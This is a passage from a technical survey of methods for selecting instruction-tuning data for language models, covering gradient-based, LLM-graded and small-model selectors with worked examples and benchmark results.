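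Nuggets avoids training but needs many forward passes. *Small Language Model as Data Prospector for Large Language Model* (2024) puts the total for Alpaca with 1,000 anchors at about 52 million. *Data Whisperer* (2025) tries to reduce the work by putting several candidates into each prompt.

### LESS: would the example move the weights the right way?

IFD and Nuggets, as first tested, look for generally useful examples. LESS, short for low-rank gradient similarity search, looks for examples that help with one particular task, which the user specifies through a query set. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, start from the effect of a single training step. Let z be a candidate, q a query example, θ the model's weights and η the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Under plain gradient descent, training on z changes the weights by −η∇ℓ(z), where ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of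 the loss on z. For a small step, the loss on q then changes by approximately

> ℓ(q; new θ) − ℓ(q; old θ) ≈ −η ∇ℓ(q) · ∇ℓ(z)

The dot stands for the same sum of products as in cosine similarity, without dividing by the lengths. Suppose a model has two weights, the query's gradient is (2, 1) and η is 0.01. A candidate with gradient (1, 1) has a dot product of 3, so training on it lowers the query loss by about 0.03. A candidate with gradient (1, −3) has a dot product of −1 and raises the loss by about 0.01. A candidate that shares no words with the query can still lower the query loss if their gradients have a positive dot product.

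Turning this into a selector for a 7-billion-parameter model takes several adjustments.

Gradients change during training, and how they change depends on the training data, which the selector hasn't chosen yet. LESS therefore first trains the model on a random 5% of the pool for four passes as a warm-up. It saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights, after each pass and measures gradients at all four checkpoints. The warm-up uses LoRA, which cuts the trainable weights in Llama-2-7B to 135 million, less than 2% of the model.

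Developers also usually train with an optimiser called Adam rather than plain gradient descent. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, m of its gradient and v of its squared gradient, and moves each weight in proportion to m/√v. Suppose a candidate's gradient on two weights is (4, 0.1), and those sizes are typical for them. Plain descent moves the first weight 40 times as far as the second, whereas Adam moves both about equally. LESS therefore represents each candidate by the update Adam would make, taking m and v from the warm-up. It uses plain gradients for the query examples, since the model doesn't train on them and the gradient gives the effect of any small step on their loss.

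The update for each example and checkpoint still has 135 million entries, so LESS shortens it to 8,192 numbers by random projection. Each new number is the sum of all the old entries, each multiplied by a randomly chosen +1 or −1. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma shows that such projections tend to preserve dot products up to a common scale, and LESS needs only the dot products.

The last adjustment corrects for response length. An example's gradient is the average over its response tokens, and this average tends to be smaller for longer responses, so a plain dot product would favour short ones. Cosine similarity removes this effect by comparing only the directions of the two vectors.

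Many tasks have parts, such as the 57 subjects in MMLU. LESS averages the query gradients within each part j at each checkpoint i to get gᵢⱼ. Writing uᵢ(z) for the candidate's shortened Adam update and ηᵢ for the average learning rate during that pass, the score is

> score(z) = maxⱼ Σᵢ ηᵢ cos(gᵢⱼ, uᵢ(z))

The sum is a weighted average over checkpoints that gives more weight to those with larger step sizes. Because LESS takes the maximum over parts, an example useful only for law questions can still get a high score. LESS keeps the highest-scoring 5% of the pool. Computing the gradients takes most of the time, but LESS can store the candidates' gradients and reuse them for other tasks.

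Xia and colleagues tested most of these choices by changing one at a time. The table gives Llama-2-7B's average score on MMLU, TyDiQA (questions about passages in several languages) and BBH (hard reasoning problems). Random selection averaged 46.0. The last two rows come from runs with a warm-up on the whole pool, so their starting point is higher.

| Change to LESS | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
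| No warm-up, plain gradients from the base model | 49.3 | 46.2 |
| One checkpoint instead of four | 49.3 | 47.8 |
| Dot product instead of cosine similarity | 49.3 | 45.7 |
| Plain gradients instead of Adam updates | 50.5 | 49.7 |
| 1,024 numbers instead of 8,192 | 49.7 | 48.4 |

Without either the warm-up or the cosine similarity, LESS does no better than random selection. When it used the dot product instead of the cosine, the examples it chose for BBH had responses averaging 19 tokens, compared with 101 with the cosine. The Adam adjustment, which takes up much of the method's theory, raised scores by less than a point.

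The pool in the main experiment held about 270,000 examples from four sources, among them Dolly, a set of 15,011 written by people. The query sets were tiny, with 285 examples for MMLU, 69 for BBH and 9 for TyDiQA. These were the 2024 results for Llama-2-7B:

| Test | Random 5% | BM25 5% | LESS 5% | Full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.5 | 47.6 | 50.2 | 51.6 |
| TyDiQA | 52.7 | 52.7 | 56.2 | 54.0 |
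| BBH | 38.9 | 39.8 | 41.5 | 43.2 |

Xia and colleagues also trained Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B. Across the three models and three tests, LESS beat random selection by 0.6 to 3.7 points in all nine cases and beat the full pool in five. But on MMLU, training on the data LESS selected lowered the untuned models' scores, from 55.3 to 54.0 for Llama-2-13B and from 62.4 to 61.8 for Mistral-7B. The pool contained little that could help those two models on MMLU, and LESS selected the least harmful 5% of it.

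LESS has other weaknesses that follow from its formula. It scores examples separately, so it does not filter out near-copies. It also aims to lower the query loss, but Xia and colleagues found that a lower loss does not always bring higher accuracy. The score has no penalty for damage to other abilities, and *Training Data Selection with Gradient Orthogonality for Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2026) argues that an example which closely matches the target task may conflict with the model's general abilities. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) argues that scores based on whole gradients are sensitive to how an example is worded, although Xia and colleagues had presented LESS as a way past surface wording.

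*LESSER* (2026) supports the central idea with a simpler method, which uses gradients from only the model's output layer and leaves the rest of the selection procedure unchanged. On Llama-2-7B it almost matched LESS on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. In 19 of 20 model-task pairs, examples with higher LESSER scores tended to reduce the query loss more. This link was somewhat stronger for LESS, so the other layers seem to add information.

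### SelectIT: ratings weighted by confidence

*SelectIT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) scores examples using both a model's ratings and its confidence in them. It prompts a base model to rate an example from 1 to 5 and reads off the probability of each of the five digits. The most probable digit is the rating, which SelectIT multiplies by the average gap between that digit's probability and those of the other four. If the top digit has probability p, the average gap is (5p − 1)/4. A rating of 4 with p = 0.6 therefore scores 4 × 0.5 = 2.0, while a rating of 3 with p = 0.9 scores 3 × 0.875, or about 2.6. An example with a lower rating can thus rank higher because the model is more confident in it, which is odd if the aim is to find the best examples.

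SelectIT repeats this with five differently worded prompts and divides the mean score by 1 + 0.2 × the standard deviation, so examples lose points if their rating depends on the prompt's wording. It then averages the results from several models, weighting each by its number of parameters. Liu and colleagues used Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, which gives the largest model 78% of the weight. Someone tuning the 7-billion-parameter model would have to run one ten times its size, although they present the method as free of outside resources.

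They kept the top 20% of a version of Alpaca with responses written by GPT-4. Over six benchmarks, Llama-2-7B averaged 36.2 when trained on this subset and 34.1 when trained on the full set. Llama-2-13B averaged 47.1 on the subset and 44.7 on the full set. With subsets chosen by IFD, the 7B model averaged 35.4 and the 13B model 45.9. The comparison did not include a random subset.

### DiverseEvol: filling the gaps in what the model has seen

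DiverseEvol selects examples for coverage and ignores quality. In *Self-Evolved Diverse Data Sampling for Efficient Instruction Tuning*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2023) first train LLaMA-7B on 100 random examples. They use the tuned model to embed every example in the pool, then add the 100 unused examples that are farthest from their nearest neighbours in the training set. Starting again from the base model, they train on all 200 examples and repeat the process, reaching 1,100 examples after ten rounds. Since the embeddings come from the latest model, the distances change as the model learns. The published algorithm compares candidates only with examples in the training set at the start of the round, so two near-copies could be added together.

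GPT-4 scored the models' answers, and Wu and colleagues expressed each total score as a percentage of ChatGPT's. Across three pools and three sets of prompts, DiverseEvol beat random sampling in all nine comparisons. The margin was 6.6 to 9.2 points on Dolly, but only 1.4 to 1.7 on Alpaca with GPT-4's responses. For each result, they reported the best of the eleven training-set sizes after seeing the test results. This inflates both methods' scores but doesn't obviously favour DiverseEvol.

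Other teams have had less success with these selectors. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* tested IFD, Nuggets and SelectIT on IFEval and found that training on the full pool worked better than training on any of their subsets. The paper suggests that obeying explicit constraints depends more on coverage than on the quality of single examples. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu et al., 2024) found that nearly all such methods struggled to beat random selection on much larger pools.

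### Which of these methods train a selector?

Training a selector usually means training a model on labelled examples to tell good data from bad. TeGit, which the JAIR survey includes, does this by having ChatGPT turn documents into instruction data, then using the results to train one Llama 2 model to write tasks and another to judge them. InstructionGPT-4, a selector for models that also handle images, trains a small network to predict data quality, but the survey lists it under indicators.

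IFD and LESS train a model briefly and then measure its losses or gradients. This training uses no labels for good and bad data, and IFD can skip it. Nuggets and SelectIT score data without training a model first. DiverseEvol repeatedly trains a draft of the target model, but it chooses data with a fixed distance rule.

The survey bases its "high" rating for adaptability on tuning with domain data, an argument that fits TeGit's judge but not the other selectors. LESS, which the survey doesn't discuss, needs only new query examples and their gradients to adapt to a new task. A user of Nuggets could likewise swap in anchors from the new domain. IFD, SelectIT and DiverseEvol, as their developers describe them, have no input through which a user could specify a task.

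## How do black-box LLM scorers grade examples, and how reliable are the grades?

A black-box LLM scorer uses the model's written replies, because losses and gradients are available only to someone who can run the model, and vendors of the strongest commercial models don't allow that. The results therefore depend heavily on the prompt. AlpaGasus asks the model for a grade, InsTag asks for tags, and DEITA asks for a ranking of several versions of the same example.

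### AlpaGasus: a single grade

The AlpaGasus prompt has a blank for the quality to be rated, which Chen and colleagues filled with "accuracy". They gave ChatGPT the instruction, any extra input and the response, and asked for a grade out of 5, followed by an explanation on the next line. Because a language model writes its reply in order, the explanation can't affect the grade.

ChatGPT graded in half-point steps, and Chen and colleagues chose the threshold of 4.5 after looking at the distribution of grades. In the Alpaca dataset, 9,229 examples scored at least 4.5 and about 39,000 scored at least 4. So about 30,000 examples, more than half the pool, scored exactly 4, and the grades can't be used to rank them against each other. A model trained on all 39,000 beat the model trained on the full dataset on two of four prompt sets and had no advantage on the other two.

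Chen and colleagues show most of GPT-4's verdicts in charts, which the JAIR survey converts to win rates, where 1 means parity. Over 730 prompts, models trained on the 9,229 examples scored 1.07 against models trained on all of Alpaca, at both 7 and 13 billion parameters. The smaller model had 48 more wins than losses, and 17 of those 48 came from a single set of 80 prompts. If ties were as common as in the human comparison, the margin of sampling error would be about 0.05, and the result would be only just distinguishable from parity.

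Beating the full pool is also weak evidence that the grades are reliable. In *The Harder the Better*, Shang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained three Llama 3 models on 2,600 random Alpaca examples, and these models beat their full-data counterparts in 64% to 73% of comparisons. A sample of the same size from the AlpaGasus data did better than the random one for two of the three models.

Filtering for one quality can also change the mix of topics. AlpaGasus kept only 85 of Alpaca's 718 coding examples, removing 88% of them compared with 82% of the whole pool. Chen and colleagues blame this for the model's relatively weak coding.

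### InsTag: counting what a query asks for

Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *#InsTag*, asked ChatGPT to describe queries instead of grading them. Their prompt shows a few examples of the format and asks for tags that name the user's intentions. With no fixed list to choose from, ChatGPT produced over 100,000 different tags, which they cleaned up in four steps:

1. Drop tags that occur fewer than 20 times, which leaves 8,541.
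2. Standardise capitals, punctuation and word endings, so that "Information Retrieval" and "information_retrieval" become one tag. This leaves 7,157.
3. Embed the tags and merge those with nearly the same meaning, such as "request for information" and "information request". This leaves 6,587.
4. Merge tags that almost always occur together, such as "loop" and "for loop".

InsTag measures an example's complexity by its number of tags, and a dataset's diversity by the share of all tags that it contains. It sorts the pool from most tags to fewest and works down the list, taking each example that has a tag not yet covered. At the end of the list, it clears its record of covered tags and goes through the remaining examples again, repeating this until it has filled the budget. Suppose three examples have the tags {python, debugging, web}, {python, web} and {poetry}. The first pass takes the first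 and third examples, and the second pass takes the remaining one.

Lu and colleagues chose 6,000 examples averaging 16.6 tags each from a pool of 306,044 averaging 4.5. LLaMA-13B trained on these 6,000 scored 6.44 on MT-Bench, against 6.39 for Vicuna, which was trained on 125,000 conversations. They also built ten subsets of 6,000 examples, with averages from 6.7 to 16.6 tags, and all ten beat a random subset. However, the ten subsets covered every tag and the random one only 72%, so coverage may explain part of the gain. Across the ten, scores still tended to rise with the average number of tags, though not steadily.

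GPT-4 judged InsTag's tags correct for 96% of 2,000 queries, but human annotators checked only 40 cases. InsTag uses only the queries, so even with perfect tags, a wrong response doesn't affect which examples are selected. ChatGPT tags each user turn of a conversation separately, so selecting for many tags probably favours long conversations.

### DEITA: ranking variants, then training a scorer

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, found that ChatGPT gives most examples similar grades when it sees them one at a time. Their selector, DEITA (data-efficient instruction tuning for alignment), has ChatGPT compare versions of an example that differ by design:

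1. Take 2,000 random Alpaca examples as seeds.
2. Have ChatGPT rewrite each instruction five times in succession, making it more complex each time, for instance by adding constraints or reasoning steps.
3. Show ChatGPT all six versions in one prompt and have it rank and score their complexity.
4. Do the same with the responses, which ChatGPT makes more helpful and detailed each time, to get scores for quality.
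5. Train two LLaMA models with 7 billion parameters to predict the two scores, and run them over the pool.
6. Multiply each example's complexity by its quality and sort by the product. Take examples from the top, skipping any whose embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.9 or more to one already chosen.

The paper calls the number in the last step a distance, but the rule only makes sense if it is a similarity. Multiplying complexity by quality favours examples that do reasonably well on both. An example with complexity 5 and quality 2 gets 10, while one with complexity 3 and quality 4 gets 12, although both pairs add up to 7.

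*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) independently supports comparing versions side by side. It tested how well a judge model picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. Scoring each response separately captured 21% of the possible gain over random choice, while comparing them directly captured 61%. DEITA's scorers have a harder task, though, because they must compare examples as different as a tax question and a coding question, whereas ChatGPT only ranked versions of the same example.

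The JAIR survey lists DEITA among black-box scorers, but DEITA also fits the survey's definition of a trained selector, which is a fine-tuned LLM that scores data. DEITA gives ChatGPT only the seed examples and their variants, and the two fine-tuned LLaMA models score the pool. This avoids an API call for every example, but the LLaMA models were trained only on Alpaca examples and rewritten versions of them.

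Liu and colleagues tested each score separately on a stronger pool of 300,000 examples, from sets such as WizardLM and ShareGPT, and a weaker pool of 100,000, from sets such as Alpaca and Dolly. ChatGPT graded only 50,000 examples from each pool because of the API fees. The table gives MT-Bench scores for LLaMA-13B trained on 6,000 examples.

| Selector | Chosen from | Stronger pool | Weaker pool |
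|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Whole pool | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Longest responses | Whole pool | 5.94 | 5.65 |
| ChatGPT's grades for complexity | 50,000 | 5.16 | 4.87 |
| ChatGPT's grades for accuracy | 50,000 | 5.61 | 4.44 |
| DEITA's complexity scorer | 50,000 | 5.73 | 5.29 |
| DEITA's quality scorer | 50,000 | 5.85 | 5.29 |
| DEITA's complexity scorer | Whole pool | 6.27 | 5.57 |
| DEITA's quality scorer | Whole pool | 6.19 | 5.67 |

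Selecting examples by direct grades did worse than random selection in all four cases. DEITA's scorers did better than direct grades when choosing from the same 50,000 examples, but on the stronger pool they only matched random selection or fell slightly below it. They beat random selection on that pool when they could choose from all 300,000 examples. On the weaker pool, choosing the longest responses worked as well as using the trained quality scorer.

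The full DEITA method, with both scores and the near-duplicate filter, reached 6.46 on the stronger pool. In the same comparison InsTag scored 6.09, below the 6.44 that Lu and colleagues had reported for the same base model and nearly the same pool. Liu and colleagues had used InsTag's public tagger, a small LLaMA model, instead of ChatGPT. The 0.35-point gap between the two versions of InsTag is nearly as large as the 0.37-point gap between DEITA and InsTag.

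### DS2: estimating a grader's errors

In *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems*, Pang, Wei and colleagues (2024) studied how graders differ and tried to correct their errors with a selector called DS2. They pooled 300,000 examples from Flan, WizardLM, Alpaca, OpenAssistant and Dolly, and had GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct each grade all of them. Each model was prompted to rate an example's rarity, complexity and informativeness, then give it an overall rating from 1 to 10. Pang and colleagues merged the lowest four overall ratings into one grade and the highest two into another, which produced a scale from 0 to 5.

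The three models graded the same data differently. Llama and Mistral gave a large share of the examples a 3, while GPT-4o-mini spread its grades more widely. Some grades were wrong. For example, GPT-4o-mini gave a 5 to a response that denied Donald Trump had been shot in 2024, while a human gave it a 1.

DS2 describes such errors with a score transition matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that the grader gives grade j to an example whose true grade is i. A perfect grader would have 1s on the diagonal and 0s everywhere else. Two grades are enough to show the idea. Suppose that 60% of a pool is good and 40% is poor, and that a grader has this matrix:

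| True grade | Graded poor | Graded good |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Good | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The grader labels 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 60% of the pool as good. This matches the true share of good examples, so the distribution of grades does not reveal the grader's errors. Yet 0.12/0.60, or 20%, of the examples graded good are poor.

Nobody knows the true grades, so DS2 estimates the matrix from neighbouring examples. It finds each example's two nearest neighbours by embedding and assumes that all three have the same true grade. It then counts how often their grades agree. With the invented grader, the counts would come to

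> one example graded good: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60
>
> two neighbours both graded good: 0.6 × 0.8² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.42
>
> three neighbours all graded good: 0.6 × 0.8³ + 0.4 × 0.3³ ≈ 0.32

A perfect grader would give 0.60 on every line, because neighbours would always agree. DS2 uses the three observed shares to solve for the three unknowns, which are the true share of good examples and the two error rates. Assuming that the grader does better than chance rules out a second solution, in which "good" and "poor" are swapped. Six grades need more equations, but the principle is the same.

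The matrix shows how many grades in the pool are wrong, but not which ones. If 20% of the "good" grades are wrong, DS2 finds the 20% that agree least with their neighbours' grades and replaces them with grades inferred from those neighbours. Since 3 is so common, this tends to lower rare high grades, so DS2 uses a confidence setting to limit the effect. It then selects examples from the highest corrected grade downwards until it fills the budget. Within each grade, it starts with the examples farthest from their neighbours to increase diversity.

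### When neighbours mislead

Embeddings capture topic better than correctness, so "15% of 100 is 15" and "15% of 100 is 20" would be close neighbours, although only one is right. This example violates the assumption that close neighbours deserve the same grade. Pang and colleagues reply that their prompt also asks about rarity and informativeness, and that averaging over the whole pool can limit the effect of some violations. They concede that nobody can check the assumption directly without true grades.

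As indirect support, they show that neighbours' grades agree more closely after correction. For Llama, the share of examples whose grades differed from their neighbours' by an average of one point or less rose from 58% to 79%. But the correction moves grades towards those of neighbours, so agreement would rise even if the assumption were false.

DS2 also assumes that a grader's errors don't depend on what an example is about, and that its errors on neighbouring examples are independent. DS2 can detect grades that are inconsistent with those of neighbouring examples, but if a grader marks down all coding examples, a coding example's neighbours will have low grades too, and DS2 will take its low grade as correct.

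### What the correction adds

Pang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 examples, or 3.3% of the pool, and averaged its scores over five benchmarks. The model averaged 57.4 when trained on randomly selected examples and 57.7 when trained on the full pool.

| Grader | Highest raw grades | With diversity | With diversity and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 58.1 | 59.2 | 60.2 |
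| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 58.7 | 60.7 | 61.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.1 | 60.2 | 61.4 |

Every version of the selector beat the full pool. The preference for unusual examples added more (1.1, 2.0 and 2.1 points) than correcting the grades did (1.0, 0.4 and 1.2). With GPT-4o-mini's grades, nearly all the benefit of correction came from one school maths test, where the score rose from 62.0 to 67.5. Pang and colleagues used only 200 questions from that test, so the rise amounts to 11 more correct answers.

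They also applied the correction to AlpaGasus and DEITA, and repeated everything with Mistral-7B as the target model. Of the 18 resulting averages, 15 rose, two fell and one stayed the same, with a mean gain of about 0.7 points. The consistency is encouraging, but a single gain of this size could easily be chance. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction*, trained models on the same five sources with two random seeds each. When they trained on the full pool, the standard deviation of the five-test average was 2.6 points with Mistral-7B and 1.3 with Llama-3.1-8B.

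The advantage over the full pool also shrinks with other target models. It was 0.5 to 1.4 points for Mistral-7B, and for Llama-2-7B the best version of DS2 only tied with the full pool at 38.0.

### Bias, prompts and changing versions

Critics such as Shang and colleagues object that a grader's choices rest too heavily on its own internal knowledge. Selection can still work with a different grader. When Chen and colleagues replaced ChatGPT with Claude 2, the model trained on the 8,000 selected examples still beat the one trained on the full pool on three of four prompt sets. Some propose using several graders, but simply combining their favourites doesn't reliably solve the problem. Pang and colleagues built a set mainly from examples that their graders gave a 5. Llama-3.1-8B scored 58.2 when trained on this set and 57.4 when trained on randomly selected examples, while Mistral-7B scored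 48.9 and 49.3.

LLM graders may also agree least on good responses, which are the hardest to choose between. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) ranked 32 models by the quality of their answers and found that LLM evaluators tended to agree less on answers from the better models. This may be partly a statistical effect, since the correlation between two graders tends to fall when all the answers deserve similar grades. Either way, someone choosing among good responses can't rely on agreement measured on a mixture of good and bad ones.

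Current graders are much stronger than ChatGPT was in 2023 or GPT-4o-mini was in 2024, but they are still sensitive to the prompt. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares several prompts for each grader. Switching from the base prompt to a long one lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 99.6% to 82.3% and GPT-5.5's from 100% to 98.0%, but raised Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 94.8% to 98.0%. A prompt that works well for one grader may therefore work badly for its replacement.

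Grading prompts have also changed. In *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 judges the answers of partly trained models and has to write a short explanation before its rating, whereas AlpaGasus puts the rating first. The prompt also includes a warning that the material is untrusted quoted text. The same warning makes sense for grading a pool of training data, since the examples contain many instructions that a grader might follow by mistake.

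A vendor can also change the model behind an API without notice, which especially affects selection by a fixed threshold. If a new version of ChatGPT graded every Alpaca example half a point higher, the AlpaGasus threshold would select about 39,000 examples instead of 9,229, even though their order hadn't changed. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) audits 12 models that grade essays and compares versions of the same models. It calls a general tendency to grade low or high "severity". Selecting a fixed share of the pool would remove the effect of a uniform shift, provided few grades are tied.

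Requesting a dated version, as Yang and colleagues did with the July 2024 release of GPT-4o-mini, also helps while the vendor still offers it. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) expects that any chosen judge may be out of date within months, so it proposes a repeatable screening procedure. The procedure checks that a judge's scores are usable, agree with those of other judges and don't favour models from its own family.

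An open-weight grader, whose weights anyone can download, avoids unannounced changes. The DS2 results suggest that using one need not reduce quality much, at least compared with a small commercial model. Training on data selected with Mistral's raw grades led to a slightly better model than using GPT-4o-mini's (60.7 against 60.2), although Pang and colleagues had estimated that Mistral made more errors.

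Open weights can also ease a legal problem. Some vendors' terms restrict using their models' outputs to develop competing models, and it isn't obvious whether this covers using grades to select training data. The concern is greater for DEITA, which trains its scorers on ChatGPT's rankings, and greatest when a commercial model writes the training examples. Developers still have to check the licences of open-weight models.

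### Repairing weak examples

Examples with low grades can be reused instead of discarded. Yang and colleagues took the examples whose GPT-4o-mini grades were 0 to 2 after DS2's correction. They removed those that depend on exact formatting, such as code and tables, which left 123,786. They then grouped similar examples, chose representatives, and had GPT-4o-mini combine the contents of different examples into new instruction-response pairs. The model checked each pair for missing context, unclear questions and answers that missed the point, and revised the pairs with these problems. This produced 54,888 new examples.

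| Training data | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| All low-graded examples | 45.7 | 51.8 |
| Random low-graded examples | 48.3 | 54.7 |
| Longest low-graded examples | 42.7 | 57.0 |
| All high-graded examples | 50.3 | 56.0 |
| Full pool | 48.7 | 56.8 |
| Repaired examples | 52.2 | 57.4 |

The repaired data gave the best average for both models, but for Llama its lead over the full pool is well within the variation between training runs. The other rows give some reason to doubt the grades. Training on the longest low-graded examples produced a better Llama model than training on all 131,247 high-graded ones, but a much worse Mistral model. Most of these figures come from single runs.

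The checks during repair seem to matter, because combining examples without them gave only 45.6 for Mistral and 51.9 for Llama. But the same model wrote and checked the new examples, and many errors remained. When Yang and colleagues inspected 30 of these examples by hand, only 14 met all five of their criteria, and 12 had answers that were unfaithful to the sources or inconsistent.

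## Can a small model choose data for a large one?

A 7-billion-parameter model has more than 50 times as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2, so running a selector on the smaller model should save a lot of computation. Selectors use small models to embed examples so that a rule can spread its choices across the pool, to grade examples for quality, and to compute losses in place of the target model. The last use is the hardest, because the small model's losses must rank the examples in much the same order as the target's.

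### Embeddings and the k-centre rule

The k-centre problem is to choose k points, called centres, so that the greatest distance from any point to its nearest centre is as small as possible. K-centre-greedy solves it approximately by starting with one centre and repeatedly adding the point farthest from its nearest centre.

This example uses five invented points in a plane, A (0, 0), B (1, 0), C (5, 0), D (5, 1) and E (2, 4), with a budget of three and A as the first centre. The table gives each remaining point's distance to its nearest centre.

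| Point | With A | With A and D | With A, D and E |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| C | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| D | 5.1 | centre | centre |
| E | 4.5 | 4.2 | centre |

The rule adds D because it is farthest from A. C is almost a copy of D, so adding D cuts C's distance to the nearest centre from 5.0 to 1.0. The rule adds E next, and every point is then within 1.0 of a centre. In general, the greedy rule keeps the largest distance from any point to its nearest centre to at most twice the smallest possible value. However, the rule ignores quality. It would add E even if E were garbled text, which often lies far from everything else.

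Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Maybe Only 0.5% Data is Needed*, used this rule to specialise Galactica-1.3B in natural language inference, the task of judging whether one text implies another. Their pool was part of P3, a collection of older language tasks rewritten as instructions. They embedded each example by averaging a pretrained model's final internal states, used k-means to find a central example of the task, and ran k-centre-greedy from there. (They name BERT and Galactica as possible embedders. Galactica is also the target, so only BERT would make this a small-model selector.)

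The model scored 54.1% when trained on the whole pool, 56.6% on about 16,000 selected inference examples (0.5% of the pool), and 63.0% on all the inference examples (5% of the pool). The gain over the whole pool therefore came from leaving out other tasks, and selecting within the task lowered the score. Chen and colleagues also tried the examples closest to the task's centre and those farthest from it. Both gave about 32%, below the untuned model's 39.2%, so training on a badly spread subset can make the model worse. Without a random subset for comparison, it isn't clear that k-centre-greedy is needed to avoid this.

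### MoDS: small models for quality, the target for necessity

Du, Zong and Zhang (2023), in *MoDS*, grade the pool before they spread their choices, which should remove most garbled text. Their selector looks for quality, coverage and necessity:

1. Score every example with a reward model built on DeBERTa, a small text encoder, and discard those below a threshold.
2. Embed the remaining instructions with BERT and choose a seed set by k-centre-greedy.
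3. Fine-tune the target model on the seeds and have it respond to every instruction that passed the first step.
4. Score these responses with the same reward model, and keep the instructions whose responses fall below a second threshold.
5. Choose among these by k-centre-greedy, add them to the seeds, and train the original model on the combined set.

The reward model gave 6.44 to a one-sentence definition of economics and −3.09 to an example that gives 2³ + 3² as 11.

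The quality and coverage steps take little compute, but the necessity step requires an extra fine-tuning run, after which the target model must generate thousands of responses one token at a time. Generation is usually slower than computing losses on existing text. The necessity step also ties the chosen data to one target model.

The compute-heavy step seems to help. From a mixture of 214,526 examples, Du and colleagues chose 1,000 seeds and 3,000 further examples for Llama-2-7B. The resulting model beat both a model trained on 4,000 seeds chosen only for quality and coverage and one trained on the full mixture. In a separate test, a model trained on 1,000 examples chosen by k-centre-greedy beat one trained on 1,000 random examples from the same graded subset. The experiments didn't include a random subset of the whole mixture, so they don't show what the quality filter adds. ChatGPT and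 GPT-4 judged the responses, with no correction for length.

### CaR: a small grader trained on experts' edits

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Clustering and Ranking*, trained a 550-million-parameter grader on corrections to Alpaca, whereas a reward model learns from general preferences between responses. Language experts had revised 3,751 Alpaca examples, and Ge and colleagues kept the 2,541 with clear changes. They trained the grader to score each revised version above the original.

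On held-out pairs, the small model preferred the experts' version 84.25% of the time, compared with 63.19% for GPT-4. This doesn't make the small model a better judge in general, because it had trained on about 2,000 edits by the same experts and may partly have learned to recognise their habits. On pairs from a different set of prompts, its accuracy was 78.12%, compared with 65.00% for GPT-4.

The selector, CaR, takes the 1,000 highest-scoring examples and adds the best example from each of 161 clusters of embeddings. Most of those 161 are already in the top 1,000, so the final set has only 1,017 examples. The 17 that clustering adds probably account for little of the result. A better test of diversity held the total at 160 examples. Taking one example from each of 160 clusters gave a win rate of 1.37 against reference answers on one set of prompts, while taking four from each of 40 clusters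 gave 1.23.

CaR has stronger evidence behind it than most selectors. Models trained on its subset beat models trained on the full Alpaca dataset at 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, whereas models trained on 1,017 random examples did worse than the full-dataset models. PandaLM, an open judge model, made most of these comparisons. Human experts also compared the 30-billion-parameter models on 80 prompts, giving the CaR model 52 wins, 20 ties and 8 losses, or 1.55 on the survey's formula.

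When GPT-4 had written the Alpaca responses, training on CaR's subset produced a worse model than training on the whole pool. Ge and colleagues think the grader could no longer tell the examples apart. This is plausible because the grader had learned from an older model's mistakes, and GPT-4 makes fewer of them. Larger graders had similar trouble. Two Qwen models, one with 110 billion parameters, gave full marks to more than 1,800 of 2,000 examples from this pool.

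### Superfiltering: IFD from GPT-2

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), who had earlier introduced IFD, asked in *Superfiltering* whether the target model had to compute it. They selected data for Llama 2 using GPT-2, with 124 million parameters and no extra training, and the version of IFD that divides perplexities.

To check whether the two models rank examples similarly, the researchers computed Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. They also measured the share of GPT-2's chosen examples that Llama-2-7B would also have chosen.

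| Pool | Rank correlation | Overlap in top 5% | Overlap in top 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.68 | 28% | 49% |
| Alpaca with GPT-4's responses | 0.79 | 24% | 51% |
| WizardLM | 0.80 | 42% | 61% |

Li and colleagues call this strong consistency. The description fits the ranking of the whole pool, but a selector uses only the top of it. At a 5% budget on Alpaca, nearly three-quarters of the examples selected with GPT-2 differ from those selected with Llama 2. The overlap of just over a quarter is still well above the roughly 5% that two random subsets would share.

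The disagreement affects the trained models. GPT-4 used 218 prompts to compare Llama-2-7B models trained on subsets of Alpaca with one trained on the full set. The table gives the survey's win rate.

| How the subset was chosen | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| IFD from GPT-2 (124M) | 1.13 | 1.10 | 1.19 |
| IFD from GPT-Neo (1.3B) | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.16 |
| IFD from Llama-2-7B | 1.30 | 1.33 | 1.29 |

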